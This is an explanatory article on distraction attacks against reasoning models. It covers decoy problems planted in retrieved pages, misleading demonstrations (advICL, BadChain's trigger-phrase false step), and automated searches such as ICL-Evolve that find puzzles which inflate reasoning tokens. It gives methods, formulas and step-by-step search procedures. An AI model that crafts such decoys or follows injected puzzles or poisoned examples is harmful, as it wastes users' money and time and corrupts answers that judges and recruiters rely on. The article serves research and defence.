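# Attacks that distract reasoning models with examples and decoy problems in the prompt

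## What is a distraction attack on a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in intermediate text before giving its final answer. A distraction attack is text that someone deliberately adds to the model's prompt to divert its reasoning from the user's task, which lowers its accuracy, increases the computation it uses, or both.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the first human landed on Mars, and the chatbot retrieves an encyclopedia article on plans for crewed missions. Somebody has edited the article to include a Markov decision process, a textbook exercise in finding the best course of action given a list of states, the moves between them and the reward for each. The model solves the exercise step by step, checking its work along the way, and then correctly answers that nobody has landed on Mars. The user notices a longer wait at most, but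 whoever pays for the model's output is also charged for pages of arithmetic that the user never requested and will probably never see.

### How someone else's exercise becomes the model's task

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 first generate reasoning tokens, in which they plan, try steps and check them, and then generate the answer. Providers usually bill both as output and often hide the reasoning from the user. The number of reasoning tokens depends largely on how much work the prompt appears to require, so someone who can add work to the prompt can increase the bill. The added material can also make the answer less accurate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* that procedures such as self-checking can draw on irrelevant information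 in the prompt and carry it into the reasoning.

The text a model reads is called its context, and the user writes only part of it. The application around the model may add search results, an uploaded file or a thread of emails. It may also add demonstrations, which are solved examples for the model to imitate. For example, the prompt might show three sums worked in a certain layout, followed by a fourth for the model to finish. The model picks up the pattern from the prompt without further training, which researchers call in-context learning.

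A model receives the question, documents and demonstrations as one run of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with a database. A programmer can write a database query so that the engine will never run data as an instruction. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and it has no inherent distinction between material to read and tasks to perform. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever solve this problem completely.

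*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for how well a model separates instructions from data. It represents a model as a function *g* that takes an instruction *s* and some data *d*. The test adds a small extra task *x*, once to the instruction and once to the data, and compares the outputs *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) and *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*). The separation score is the average difference between the two outputs. A model that just joined its inputs together would score zero, because it would treat *x* the same way in both places.

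To estimate the score from outputs alone, they built 9,160 test items, each with a telltale word. In one, the model must classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, which ends with a request for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the request instead of treating it as part of the text to classify. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answered the request, while two of Google's Gemma models only classified the sentiment. No model in the study achieved high separation. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake, but David C described the same design, a single stream of text, at the end of 2025.

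### Three kinds of material and two harms

An attacker can insert a misleading worked example, which presents a faulty method or a false result as a solution to copy. They can also insert a decoy problem, which is a harmless but laborious exercise unrelated to the user's question, as in the Mars case. Or they can insert an irrelevant sentence that contains no task. Such a sentence is called a trigger if it is short and adding it to a question raises the error rate.

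A distraction attack can cause a wrong answer, wasted computation, or both. An attack that aims to increase computation while leaving the answer correct is a slowdown attack. *OTora*, a paper on AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), calls this harm "Reasoning-Level Denial-of-Service", after the older practice of flooding a website with requests until it stops responding. The waste in an agent can also include needless tool calls.

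Each harm has its own test of success. For a slowdown attack, let *q* be the user's question, *z* the clean context and *z′* the context after the attacker has altered it. Let *R* be the number of reasoning tokens and *A* the final answer. The attack succeeds when

*R*(*q*, *z′*) ≫ *R*(*q*, *z*) and *A*(*q*, *z′*) ≈ *A*(*q*, *z*).

The sign ≈ means that the two answers agree in content, whatever their wording. The ratio *R*(*q*, *z′*) / *R*(*q*, *z*) is the amplification factor, so a rise from 500 reasoning tokens to 5,000 is an amplification of 10. The condition sets no threshold for "far above". Reasoning length also varies between runs on an identical prompt, so a small factor from a single pair of runs is weak evidence. The condition compares the two answers only with each other, so a model that gives the same wrong answer on both pages can still meet it. Experimenters therefore have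 to report accuracy separately.

For wrong answers, Zhang and colleagues give a condition that fits any task with a pass mark. Let *M* be the model, *s* the developer's instructions, *u* the user's prompt and *u′* the same prompt with a distractor at some chosen position. A scoring function *V* returns 1 if the output completes the task that *s* sets and 0 if it does not. The attack succeeds when

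*V*(*M*(*s*, *u*)) = 1 and *V*(*M*(*s*, *u′*)) = 0.

An attack on accuracy can succeed only on questions that the model answers correctly without the distractor, so a weak model gives the attacker fewer chances. A model that makes occasional errors will also sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one by chance, so the useful measure is accuracy over a whole test set, with and without the distractor. An insertion that makes the model reason much longer and also answer wrongly counts as a successful accuracy attack but not as a successful slowdown attack, even though it wastes just as much computation as one that leaves the answer correct.

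### Who can attack, and who pays

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' threat model has no access to the model's weights, training data or architecture, or to the developer's instructions. They can only insert text, so they need somewhere to put it that will feed into the prompt.

A web page is the most open of these. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in the Common Crawl web archive for instructions aimed at language models and confirmed 12,075 cases. Site operators had written 80.6% of them, 17.6% came from outside contributors, such as people who post job advertisements on a platform, and 1.8% came from user comments. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,300. About 4,000 of these served to protect the site's data, so many of the "attackers" are site owners who want AI systems to leave their content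 alone.

Few of these insertions resemble the Mars case. About 99% try to override the model's task, and none of the ten most common templates contains a laborious problem. The search would have missed most decoys, since it looked for 3,963 known phrases and a plain puzzle need not contain any of them. It did find some insertions with a similar aim. The most common template is a demand for a quantity of random numbers, and another, found on 1,018 hosts, is a demand to repeat one fixed string endlessly. In an April 2026 post about its own sweep of Common Crawl, Google describes a page that lures AI readers to a second page where the text never stops loading, perhaps to waste their resources. These are crude versions of a slowdown attack that consume visible output or loading time rather than hidden reasoning. They show that some site owners have a motive for such attacks, but neither survey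 is evidence that anyone has planted many decoy problems on the public web.

The page's author writes the distracting paragraph once, and every model that later retrieves the page does extra reasoning because of it. The company behind the application pays for that reasoning if the user has a flat subscription, and the user pays if they are billed by the token. In either case, the user has to wait longer for an answer.

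A person who supplies a document has a narrower target. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a command in their own. If the candidate replaced the command with a decoy problem, the recruiter would pay for the extra reasoning. If the hidden material distorted the scores instead, the recruiter would get the wrong shortlist and other candidates would lose interviews.

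Someone who submits text to an AI judge can do much the same. Developers use these judges in benchmarks and in training to decide which of two answers is better. Zhang and colleagues describe an author who adds a hard maths problem to one answer and instructs the judge to rate that answer higher if the judge solves the problem. A wrong verdict harms whoever wrote the other answer, as well as any developer who trains a new model on such verdicts.

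An attacker who contributes to a prompt library, a shared collection of ready-made prompts and examples, can harm everyone who copies the examples, each time they use them. Two papers that predate current reasoning models describe the danger. *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (2023) considers a model publisher who appends manipulative text to the demonstrations where users cannot see it. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) found that altered demonstrations could also mislead a model on questions the attacker had never seen, and that using more demonstrations could make the problem worse.

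### Neighbouring attacks

In ordinary prompt injection, the attacker inserts a command, such as one to approve a candidate, send an email or recommend a shop, and wants the model to carry it out. An attacker who inserts a decoy puzzle usually has no use for the solution, and the harm is the effort the model wastes or the error it makes. The two attacks still overlap, because the puzzle often reaches the model by the same route as an injected command and exploits the same lack of a boundary between instructions and data.

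A jailbreak is an attempt, typically by the user, to get prohibited output from a model, such as instructions for a weapon. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against distraction, since a logic puzzle is not a harmful request. Zverev and colleagues argue more generally that what matters about an instruction in the data is its source, which a filter for harmful content does not check.

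A backdoor is built into the model during training. The attacker poisons the training data so that a chosen phrase later triggers the behaviour, as Liu, Li and colleagues did in *BadThink* to make models reason at excessive length. A distraction attack does not change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the text is removed from the prompt. Accidental noise is irrelevant text that nobody planted to do harm, such as a navigation menu in a retrieved page or a surplus figure in a word problem.

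Distraction attacks can be hard to separate from ordinary prompt injection, because the decoy often comes with an instruction to solve it or a supposed reason why the answer depends on it. Zhang and colleagues pair each of their puzzles with such an instruction and call the combination a "structurally distinct subclass" of prompt injection because it exploits the chain of reasoning. The label "distinct" seems right when the harm is wasted computation, since the instruction without the puzzle gives the model little to compute. It seems only sometimes right when the harm is a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary injections without puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell below 1% either way, although some other models lost more accuracy to certain puzzles than to the plain commands. They had also chosen puzzles that conflict with the main task, so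 that a model could not satisfy both.

The other awkward case is an irrelevant fact that nobody planted. Zverev and colleagues give an example in which the unplanted text contains a real task. A model has to summarise a user's emails, one of which is from a colleague asking for a confirmation, and the model sends the confirmation itself. The colleague meant no harm and was writing to a person, so this is not an attack, which by definition needs an attacker. But the model receives the same tokens whatever the writer's motives, and a defence that relies on spotting malice won't work here because there is none. The term "distractor" therefore covers both planted and accidental material, while "distraction attack" covers only the planted kind. Experiments with accidental distractors are still informative about attacks, but they probably understate the danger, since an attacker can try a thousand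 sentences and keep the most harmful one.

That sort of search can use "in-context examples" in a second way, which is easy to confuse with the one above. In an attack on demonstrations, the examples are in the target model's prompt and the target imitates them. In a search, the attacker can show a few decoys that have worked before to a separate model of their own and have it write similar ones. The target receives only the decoy that the attacker finally picks, not those examples.

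## Can misleading worked examples in a prompt corrupt a model's reasoning?

Misleading examples often corrupted the reasoning of language models from 2023 and 2024. There is much less evidence on reasoning models, because researchers have mostly tested them with examples that weren't meant to mislead. In several studies, even those examples lowered accuracy.

### What a model takes from an example

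A demonstration can show a model how to lay out its answer, which answers it may choose from, and how to get from the question to the answer. An attacker can change the layout, swap the labels on some examples, or put a false step into a worked solution, all without touching the user's question.

Layout matters most when a program reads the model's output. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that common scoring programs for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, take the last number in the output as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a box, and the programs marked some correct answers as wrong. Adding examples raised the scores mainly because the models then used a layout that the programs could read. An attacker could presumably cause the same error with examples in a layout that the program misreads, although they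 did not test this.

The content of the examples mattered much less in their tests. When they replaced half of the tokens in each example with a placeholder, Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from Alibaba, scored about as well as before. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B did gain accuracy from intact examples, perhaps because they struggled to generate the steps themselves. A plausible false step is a harder test than garbled text, because it gives the model something wrong to copy instead of only removing information.

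### Small edits to the examples

*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* introduced advICL, an attack that edits only the inputs of the demonstrations, leaving their correct labels and the user's question unchanged. The attacker may insert, delete or swap characters, or replace a word.

Each edited input *x′* has to stay close in meaning to the original *x*. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, written *e*(*x*) and *e*(*x′*), and the attacker computes their cosine similarity:

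cos(*x*, *x′*) = *e*(*x*) · *e*(*x′*) / (‖*e*(*x*)‖ ‖*e*(*x′*)‖).

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and advICL requires at least 0.8 for each example. A single limit for the whole prompt would let the attacker heavily alter one example as long as the others stayed intact. When the prompt contained eight film-review sentences as examples, human annotators judged 90% of the edited sets natural under separate limits and 74% under a single limit.

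The search first ranks the words in the demonstrations by their importance to the model's prediction. It then tries the four kinds of edit on each word in turn and keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label. It stops when the model's answer becomes wrong or when it runs out of attempts. The attacker needs the model's scores for possible next tokens, which an ordinary chatbot does not display, but does not need access to the weights.

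In one case, LLaMA-7B classified an article about a footballer as "Athlete" with 89% probability when given clean examples. After a few small edits to the examples, such as misspelling "River" as "Rievr" in an article about a Romanian river, it chose "Artist" with 48% probability.

The experiments covered three models (GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B) and four classification tasks. With eight demonstrations on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia articles to sort by topic, the attack cut LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 77.8% to 1.8%. Its success rate, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, was 97.7%, compared with 59.4% with one demonstration.

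Attack success rose with the number of examples for every model and task, probably in part because each extra example gives the attacker more words to edit. The experiments do not separate this effect from any weakness that extra examples might cause on their own.

The basic attack requires the attacker to know the user's question. The transferable version instead uses 15 practice questions that the model answers correctly. The attacker uses advICL to edit the demonstrations against one practice question, then edits the result further against the next. They keep a new version only if it lowers accuracy on the full set of 15, and they go through the set three times in shuffled order. "Transferable" here refers to new questions rather than new models, since the attacker searches on the same model they later attack.

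The table gives success rates on LLaMA-7B. For unseen questions, the rate is the relative drop in average accuracy.

| Task | Known question, 1 example | Known question, 8 examples | Unseen questions, 1 example | Unseen questions, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (article topics) | 59% | 98% | 73% | 72% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 42% | 56% | 15% | 41% |
| TREC (question types) | 42% | 91% | 22% | 50% |
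| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 78% | 100% | 20% | 10% |

On DBpedia, the transferable attack used a poisoned set of eight examples to cut accuracy on unseen questions from about 79% to 22%, so one such set could mislead many users. On RTE, accuracy fell only from 64% to 58%. Adding examples did not reliably strengthen this attack, since its success on RTE halved between one example and eight. The evidence that more examples make an attack more effective is therefore strong only when the attacker knows the question.

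### False steps in worked solutions

In the advICL experiments, models had to pick a label. For harder tasks, developers often use chain-of-thought prompting, in which each demonstration includes intermediate steps that an attacker can corrupt.

Suppose a demonstration works out the average of 2, 4 and 9. It adds the numbers to get 15, counts the two gaps between them, and divides by 2 to get 7.5. The correct divisor is 3, which gives 5. The user then asks for the average of 3, 5 and 10. A model that copies the demonstration's procedure adds the numbers to get 18, divides by 2 and answers 9 instead of 6. A model that can already calculate averages might ignore the example, or it might use extra tokens to resolve the conflict between the two methods.

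Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, tested examples with faulty steps but correct final answers. One task was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so five plus five is written 11. Each example had eight sound steps, and they added two, four or six false ones. GPT-3.5 saw three such examples before each question. Its accuracy fell from 46.4% with clean examples to 23.2%, 10.1% and 6.0% as the number of false steps rose. Irrelevant but true statements, such as a list of the oceans, did less damage and left accuracy at 39.3%, 30.3% and 26.6%.

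Generating several solutions and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 61.5% with clean examples, but the same method reached only 7.5% when each example contained six false steps. The errors were apparently too consistent for voting to remove them.

Base 9 arithmetic favours the attacker because a model that has rarely seen such sums has to rely on the examples. False steps did less harm when GPT-3.5 worked out family relationships, lowering its average accuracy from 45.7% to 32.8%.

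An example can also do harm without containing any error. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define the usefulness of example *i* in a set *D* as

*R*(*D* without *i*) − *R*(*D*),

where *R* is the expected error rate on the questions of interest. A negative value means that the model does better without the example. In their maths tests, they added irrelevant numbers to the example problems, such as the weight of some marbles that the solver only has to count, and left the solutions unchanged. For sentiment, they edited sentences so that the opinion reversed, and corrected the labels to match. Both kinds of change could substantially reduce accuracy on ordinary questions, especially for smaller models and when many examples were altered. On sentiment, some models did worse than with no examples at all. Checking that every answer in a prompt library is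 correct will therefore not catch all harmful examples.

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more selective attack, in which the model applies a false step only when a code phrase appears. The attacker adds the phrase to the questions in some demonstrations, inserts a false step after the correct ones, and changes the final answers to match. For arithmetic, the false step multiplies the result by 2.1. The phrase must also appear in the user's question, whereas advICL leaves the question unchanged. The paper assumes the attacker is a malicious prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts the prompt on its way to the model. It calls the attack a backdoor, although the model's weights are unchanged.

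The attack's average success rate over six reasoning tasks was 76.6% on Llama2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM2 and 97.0% on GPT-4. An attack counted as successful if the model adopted the false step, even if it didn't reach the exact answer the attacker wanted. In one setting on the MATH competition problems, GPT-4 adopted the step 82.4% of the time but gave the intended answer only 47.1% of the time, because giving that answer also required solving the problem correctly. When the phrase was absent, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K was 90.9%, compared with 91.2% with clean examples, so a user who tried the poisoned examples on ordinary questions would probably not have noticed a difference.

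The attack depended on the false step. When the attacker changed the final answers without adding a step to explain the change, the attack's success rate never exceeded 18.3%. When asked to interpret the code phrase, GPT-4 described it as a sign that the problem needed an extra operation. This may explain why a model that could already solve school maths followed the examples. They appeared to define the phrase, and the model had no other information about what it meant.

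Some changes to the prompt also weakened the attack. On GSM8K, moving the phrase from the end of the user's question to the beginning cut the success rate from 97% to 10%. Randomly reordering the steps within each example cut it to 37.7%, but also lowered GPT-4's accuracy with clean examples from 91.2% to 83.6%.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible. *ELBA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, also supports this. BadChain succeeded 79.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 99.2% on LLaMA-3-8B, which was the more accurate of the two on clean GSM8K questions. A model that is good at picking up patterns from examples will also pick up bad ones. But these results compare only a few models that differ in many ways, and none of them is a reasoning model in the sense used here, so they do not establish that training a model to reason at length makes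 it easier to mislead.

### Do examples still matter for reasoning models?

Reasoning models generate their own steps, so developers often don't need to supply any. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, states that few-shot prompting, or adding a few solved examples, "consistently degrades its performance". The report gives no figures with that claim. It recommends that users describe the problem and the output format instead. A developer who follows this advice has no examples in the prompt for an attacker to alter, although a retrieved document could still contain a worked solution.

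In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on three small Qwen3 models and two distilled models (smaller models trained on R1's output). For each question, they retrieved similar problems with detailed solutions by R1 and placed them in the prompt. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three examples lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4–8%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its individual figures are noisy, but accuracy fell for all five models on both tests.

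One failure resembles the copied procedure in the averaging example. A worked solution listed the pairs forbidden by a rule against choosing two neighbours. The new problem, about a row of chairs, only forbade choosing three consecutive chairs, but the model applied the stricter rule from the example. Wang and colleagues also describe a model copying the claim that two sets of digits each sum to 18, but this is weaker evidence because the claim is also true in the new problem.

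To see where the damage occurs, they split the model's work into two stages. Let *x* be the question, *D* the demonstrations, *z* the reasoning and *y* the answer. Then

*p*(*y*, *z* | *x*, *D*) = *p*(*z* | *x*, *D*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*, *D*).

The examples can distort the reasoning, the step from the reasoning to the answer, or both. Wang and colleagues had models reason with one example in the prompt, then removed the example before the models answered. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt, but lower than with no example at all. This suggests that the example harmed both the reasoning and the step from the reasoning to the answer.

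Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. Examples usually helped distilled R1 models, and one example worked better than several. With five examples, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% to 43.3%.

The results without examples make this hard to accept as a general finding. The 32-billion-parameter model scored far below the related 8-billion-parameter model, which reached 36.7%. In many of these runs, the models hardly reasoned, generating fewer than 30 reasoning tokens. The examples may have helped mostly by getting the models to reason when the original prompt had failed to. The 8-billion-parameter model, which had the best starting score on AIME 2024, fell to 23.3% with examples. This is closer to what Wang and colleagues found.

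In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests models on ordinary situations with altered rules, a later version of R1 had perfect accuracy without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules.

Examples also affect how long a model reasons. In experiments by Ge and colleagues, the correct solutions to one set of maths problems clustered around 100 reasoning tokens when the prompt contained examples, apparently because the models imitated the examples' length. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model's average number of self-checks per problem fell from 414 to fewer than 3. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which covers a model not yet trained as an assistant, reports that longer worked examples generally raised scores on a standard maths test, but that examples could restrict the length of reasoning on harder problems. An attacker might therefore be able to cause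 errors with short, correct solutions that lead the model to stop too early, though none of these studies tested such an attack.

Few studies have directly tested malicious examples on reasoning models. Wang, Ge and their colleagues used only non-malicious examples in their experiments. Even if an attack with false labels succeeded, it would be weak evidence that false reasoning steps would work too. Xiang and colleagues argue that overriding a coherent chain of steps is much harder than overriding the meaning of a label, so a reasoning model might follow a false label and still reject a false calculation.

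Much of the later work on corrupting a model's reasoning changes the weights instead. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) lists BadChain among the early attacks through the prompt, then describes several that rely on fine-tuning, which is further training on the attacker's data. Neither those results nor BadChain's 97% on GPT-4 shows what altered examples can do on their own. A proper test would compare how current reasoning models perform with no examples, with honest examples and with corrupted ones. Without the honest examples, the experimenter could mistake a drop in performance caused by few-shot prompting itself for the effect of the attack.

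## How do attackers find effective distractions by automated search?

Attackers mostly rely on trial and error. A program writes candidate texts, sends them to a reasoning model, counts the tokens the model generates in response to each, and bases the next batch on the most successful. Researchers use a more direct method based on gradients for many other attacks on language models, but it is poorly suited to slowdown attacks.

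### Why "think longer" is hard to optimise

Someone who has a model's weights can compute a gradient, which shows how small changes to the prompt would shift the probabilities of the model's output. They also have to decide which output they want. In a typical jailbreak, the attacker picks a target string *t*, such as the opening words of a compliant answer, and changes the prompt to reduce

−log *p*(*t* | prompt).

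Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *OVERTHINK* that a slowdown attack has no specific target string. Any long chain of reasoning would do, and the attacker doesn't know in advance what it will contain.

One substitute is to make the model less likely to generate the token that ends its output. According to Kumar and colleagues, earlier work that did this produced long but incoherent text, which is no use to an attacker who wants the user to receive a normal answer. Another is to write out a long chain of reasoning and use it as the target. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) did this, but the computation required limited its targets to 3,000 tokens.

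Gradient-based attacks can still work to some extent. Kumar and colleagues report that a gradient-based attack produced up to nine times as many reasoning steps. In *RECUR* (2026), methods such as GCG, a standard gradient search, drove two of three open models to their length limit, though not reliably. But these methods need the model's weights, which companies do not release for most commercial models. To attack those models, an attacker would have to develop the text on an open model and hope that it also works on the target.

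An attacker without access to the model's weights can only send prompts and count tokens, and the counts are noisy. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, with no attack, o1 used an average of 751 reasoning tokens with a spread of 410, and DeepSeek-R1 used 711 with a spread of 635. Each measurement also costs money, and more effective decoys cost more to test. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), which covers robots that read text in their surroundings, describes a way to reduce this cost. The attacker scores each candidate using only the first part of the model's output, then runs the full generation for the few that rank highest.

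The starting point matters too, because most changes to a prompt do not lengthen the reasoning. When Kumar and colleagues reworded documents to make them vaguer, o1's reasoning fell to 0.78 times its normal length. They then tried to lengthen it by optimising the document with TextGrad, a tool in which a language model repeatedly criticises and revises a text. The reasoning instead fell to 0.63 times its normal length, and accuracy dropped to 60%. A plain decoy problem increased the reasoning to 6.6 times its normal length, but accuracy fell to 40% and the decoy often showed up in the answer. They therefore chose a laborious type of puzzle first and searched only among variants of it.

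### ICL-Evolve step by step

Kumar and colleagues call their search ICL-Evolve, though some of their tables use an older name, ICL-Genetic. "ICL" stands for in-context learning, because a language model writes the new decoys from examples. The attacker tests each decoy *d* with a stand-in question *q̂* and a stand-in document *ẑ*, so they do not need to know what the user will ask. The score is the average logarithm of the reasoning tokens over *n* runs:

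*Q*(*d*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log *R*(*q̂*, *d* + *ẑ*).

The logarithm reduces the effect of a single unusually long run. For example, a decoy that takes 2,000 tokens in one run and 18,000 in another averages 10,000 tokens, but its average logarithm is the same as that of a decoy that takes 6,000 tokens both times. It would therefore rank below a decoy that takes 7,000 tokens in both runs.

The search then goes as follows:

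1. Score each decoy in a starting set.
2. Rank the decoys and divide each score by the total, so that the shares add up to 1. Keep decoys from the top of the list until their combined share reaches a threshold *τ*.
3. Draw a few of these at random, giving higher scores a better chance.
4. Show the drawn decoys and their scores to a second language model, and have it write new ones.
5. Score the new decoys, add them to the pool and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, take the decoy with the highest score.

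In step 4, a model that is simply asked for variants tends to produce near copies, and the search stalls. Kumar and colleagues therefore use verbalized sampling, in which the model estimates how probable each new decoy is and outputs only those it puts below 0.2. The procedure does not check these estimates, but the request pushes the model towards less typical puzzles.

To see how the selection works, take five decoys that cause 3,000, 6,000, 9,000, 12,000 and 15,000 reasoning tokens, and a threshold of 0.4.

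| Reasoning tokens | Natural logarithm | Share of total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9.62 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| 12,000 | 9.39 | 0.210 | 0.424 |
| 9,000 | 9.10 | 0.203 | 0.627 |
| 6,000 | 8.70 | 0.194 | 0.821 |
| 3,000 | 8.01 | 0.179 | 1.000 |

The running total passes 0.4 at the second decoy, so the search keeps the top two and draws between them with probabilities of about 51% and 49%. The best decoy causes five times as many tokens as the worst, but its share is only a fifth larger because the logarithm shrinks the differences. With shares this even, a threshold of 0.4 keeps roughly the top 40% of decoys, and the selection depends mostly on this cutoff.

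Kumar and colleagues describe the task as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each decoy is a machine, each run of the model is a pull of the lever, and the payout depends on the number of reasoning tokens. A player who always uses the best machine found so far (exploitation) may miss a better one, while a player who keeps trying new machines (exploration) wastes money on bad ones. A low threshold favours exploitation because the second model receives only the strongest decoys. A higher threshold and the request for improbable variants favour exploration.

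The comparison is loose. In the textbook problem, the player goes back to promising machines to measure them better, but the published pseudocode for ICL-Evolve runs every decoy the same number of times when it first appears and never retests it. The winner has the highest of many noisy scores, so luck probably raised its score. An attacker would need fresh runs to learn how strong it is.

The score also doesn't measure whether the model still answers the user's question correctly. The attacker handles that with separate instructions around the decoy. With a different score, the same kind of loop could search for something else, such as wrong answers, as CatAttack does. A developer could also use the results to train a more robust model.

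In tests on o3-mini, Kumar and colleagues varied the number of examples in step 4 and the threshold. Results were most stable with two to four examples and a threshold between 0.2 and 0.6. With one example or five, results varied widely and the search found poor decoys. With two or more examples and a threshold above 0.6, it found no strong decoys, probably because weak decoys were getting into the examples.

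### How much the search adds

Kumar and colleagues compared three versions of the attack on o1 to isolate the effect of the search. A general template, which presents a decoy as a necessary step and fits into any document, multiplied reasoning tokens by 9.7 without the search. The search without this template multiplied them by only 1.47. Using both multiplied the tokens by 18.1, from 751 to 13,555.

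The search therefore nearly doubled the effect of a template that already worked, and did little without one. On DeepSeek-R1, it raised the template's effect from 4.0 times to 10.5 times. Kumar and colleagues suggest that decoys built on the template give the search a good starting point. Another possible explanation is that without the template, the model has no reason to solve the puzzle, however laborious it is. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

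They also tested whether a decoy developed on one model works on another. The table shows the amplification factor for each pair.

| Decoy developed on | Tested on o1 | Tested on o1-mini | Tested on DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18.1 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| o1-mini | 2.9 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

Every decoy transferred to other models to some degree, and the one developed on o1 worked slightly better on DeepSeek-R1 than the one developed on R1 itself. Transfer was weakest from o1-mini to o1, where the decoys increased o1's reasoning only 2.9 times. The template increased it 9.7 times with no search, so an attacker who searched on the smaller model to save money would have done better against o1 by not searching.

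To save computation, Kumar and colleagues used only five questions per data set for all these comparisons of attack variants, transfer and baselines. Each question therefore counts for 20 percentage points of accuracy, and the gap between 12.0 and 10.5 could easily be chance. Their larger tests, with at least 100 questions from each data set, used the general template without ICL-Evolve because the search would have taken too much computation at that scale. The highest figure in the paper, a 46-fold increase, comes from these larger tests, without the search.

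Other researchers have found smaller gains. *POT* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions of the attack on MathQA, a set of maths word problems. The search raised the amplification factor from 5.7 to 6.9 on o1, from 4.7 to 6.4 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 5.2 to 5.7 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On o1, the searched decoys lengthened the reasoning by more than 20% on only 48% of questions, so many attempts had almost no effect despite the high average. Accuracy also fell from 95% to 70%, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found no loss on o1. *RECUR* also reports poor results on open models for a baseline labelled "Overthinking", which is apparently the same attack. Both papers promote rival methods, so their researchers had little reason to tune this one carefully, but the near doubling on five questions is probably still not typical.

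### Three searches without a planted puzzle

ICL-Evolve inserts a decoy into a document without changing the user's question. Three other searches use no decoy. POT adds a phrase to the question. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026, ICML) uses a hierarchical genetic algorithm to break the question's logic. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, NDSS) replaces the entire prompt with a short string of tokens.

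| | Genetic algorithm | ThinkTrap | POT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search varies | Premises and final question of a problem | 20 numbers that determine a 20-token prompt | A short phrase merged into the question |
| Score | Length of reasoning and number of hesitation words | Length of output, up to 4,096 tokens | Increase in reasoning tokens, plus a bonus for an unchanged answer |
| Search budget | About 60 runs per model | 10,000 to 100,000 tokens | Up to 50 rounds of 30 candidates |
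| Models | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Eight, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 | o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Main result | Longest output up to 26.1 times the original | Outputs of over 4,000 tokens within the budget | 2.6 to 8.3 times the reasoning tokens |

Only POT is strictly a slowdown attack, because its score rewards keeping the answer unchanged. The other two send the model prompts that have no proper answer, so they suit an attacker who wants to overload a service rather than one who wants to go unnoticed by its users.

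### Breaking the question's logic

Wang, Cao and colleagues built on an earlier finding that reasoning models often reason at great length when a problem lacks information they need. Their program splits each problem into a list of premises and a final question. It then creates new problems from a population of ten by swapping the final questions of two problems, swapping single premises between them, deleting a premise, or adding one from elsewhere.

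In one case, the search began with a simple problem about how many roses somebody added to a vase. By the last generation, the problem included an unrelated premise about pastries and ended with a question about the number of pencils and crayons. The model failed to connect these parts and restarted its reasoning.

The score of a problem *x* is

*f*(*x*) = *α* × *L*(*x*) + (1 − *α*) × *M*(*x*),

where *L* is the length of the reasoning and *M* counts words such as "wait" and "but" that often accompany second thoughts. The program first converts both into standard deviations from the average of the current generation, since otherwise the token count would swamp the word count. The best problems survive unchanged, and the rest of the parents are drawn at random with better odds for higher scores.

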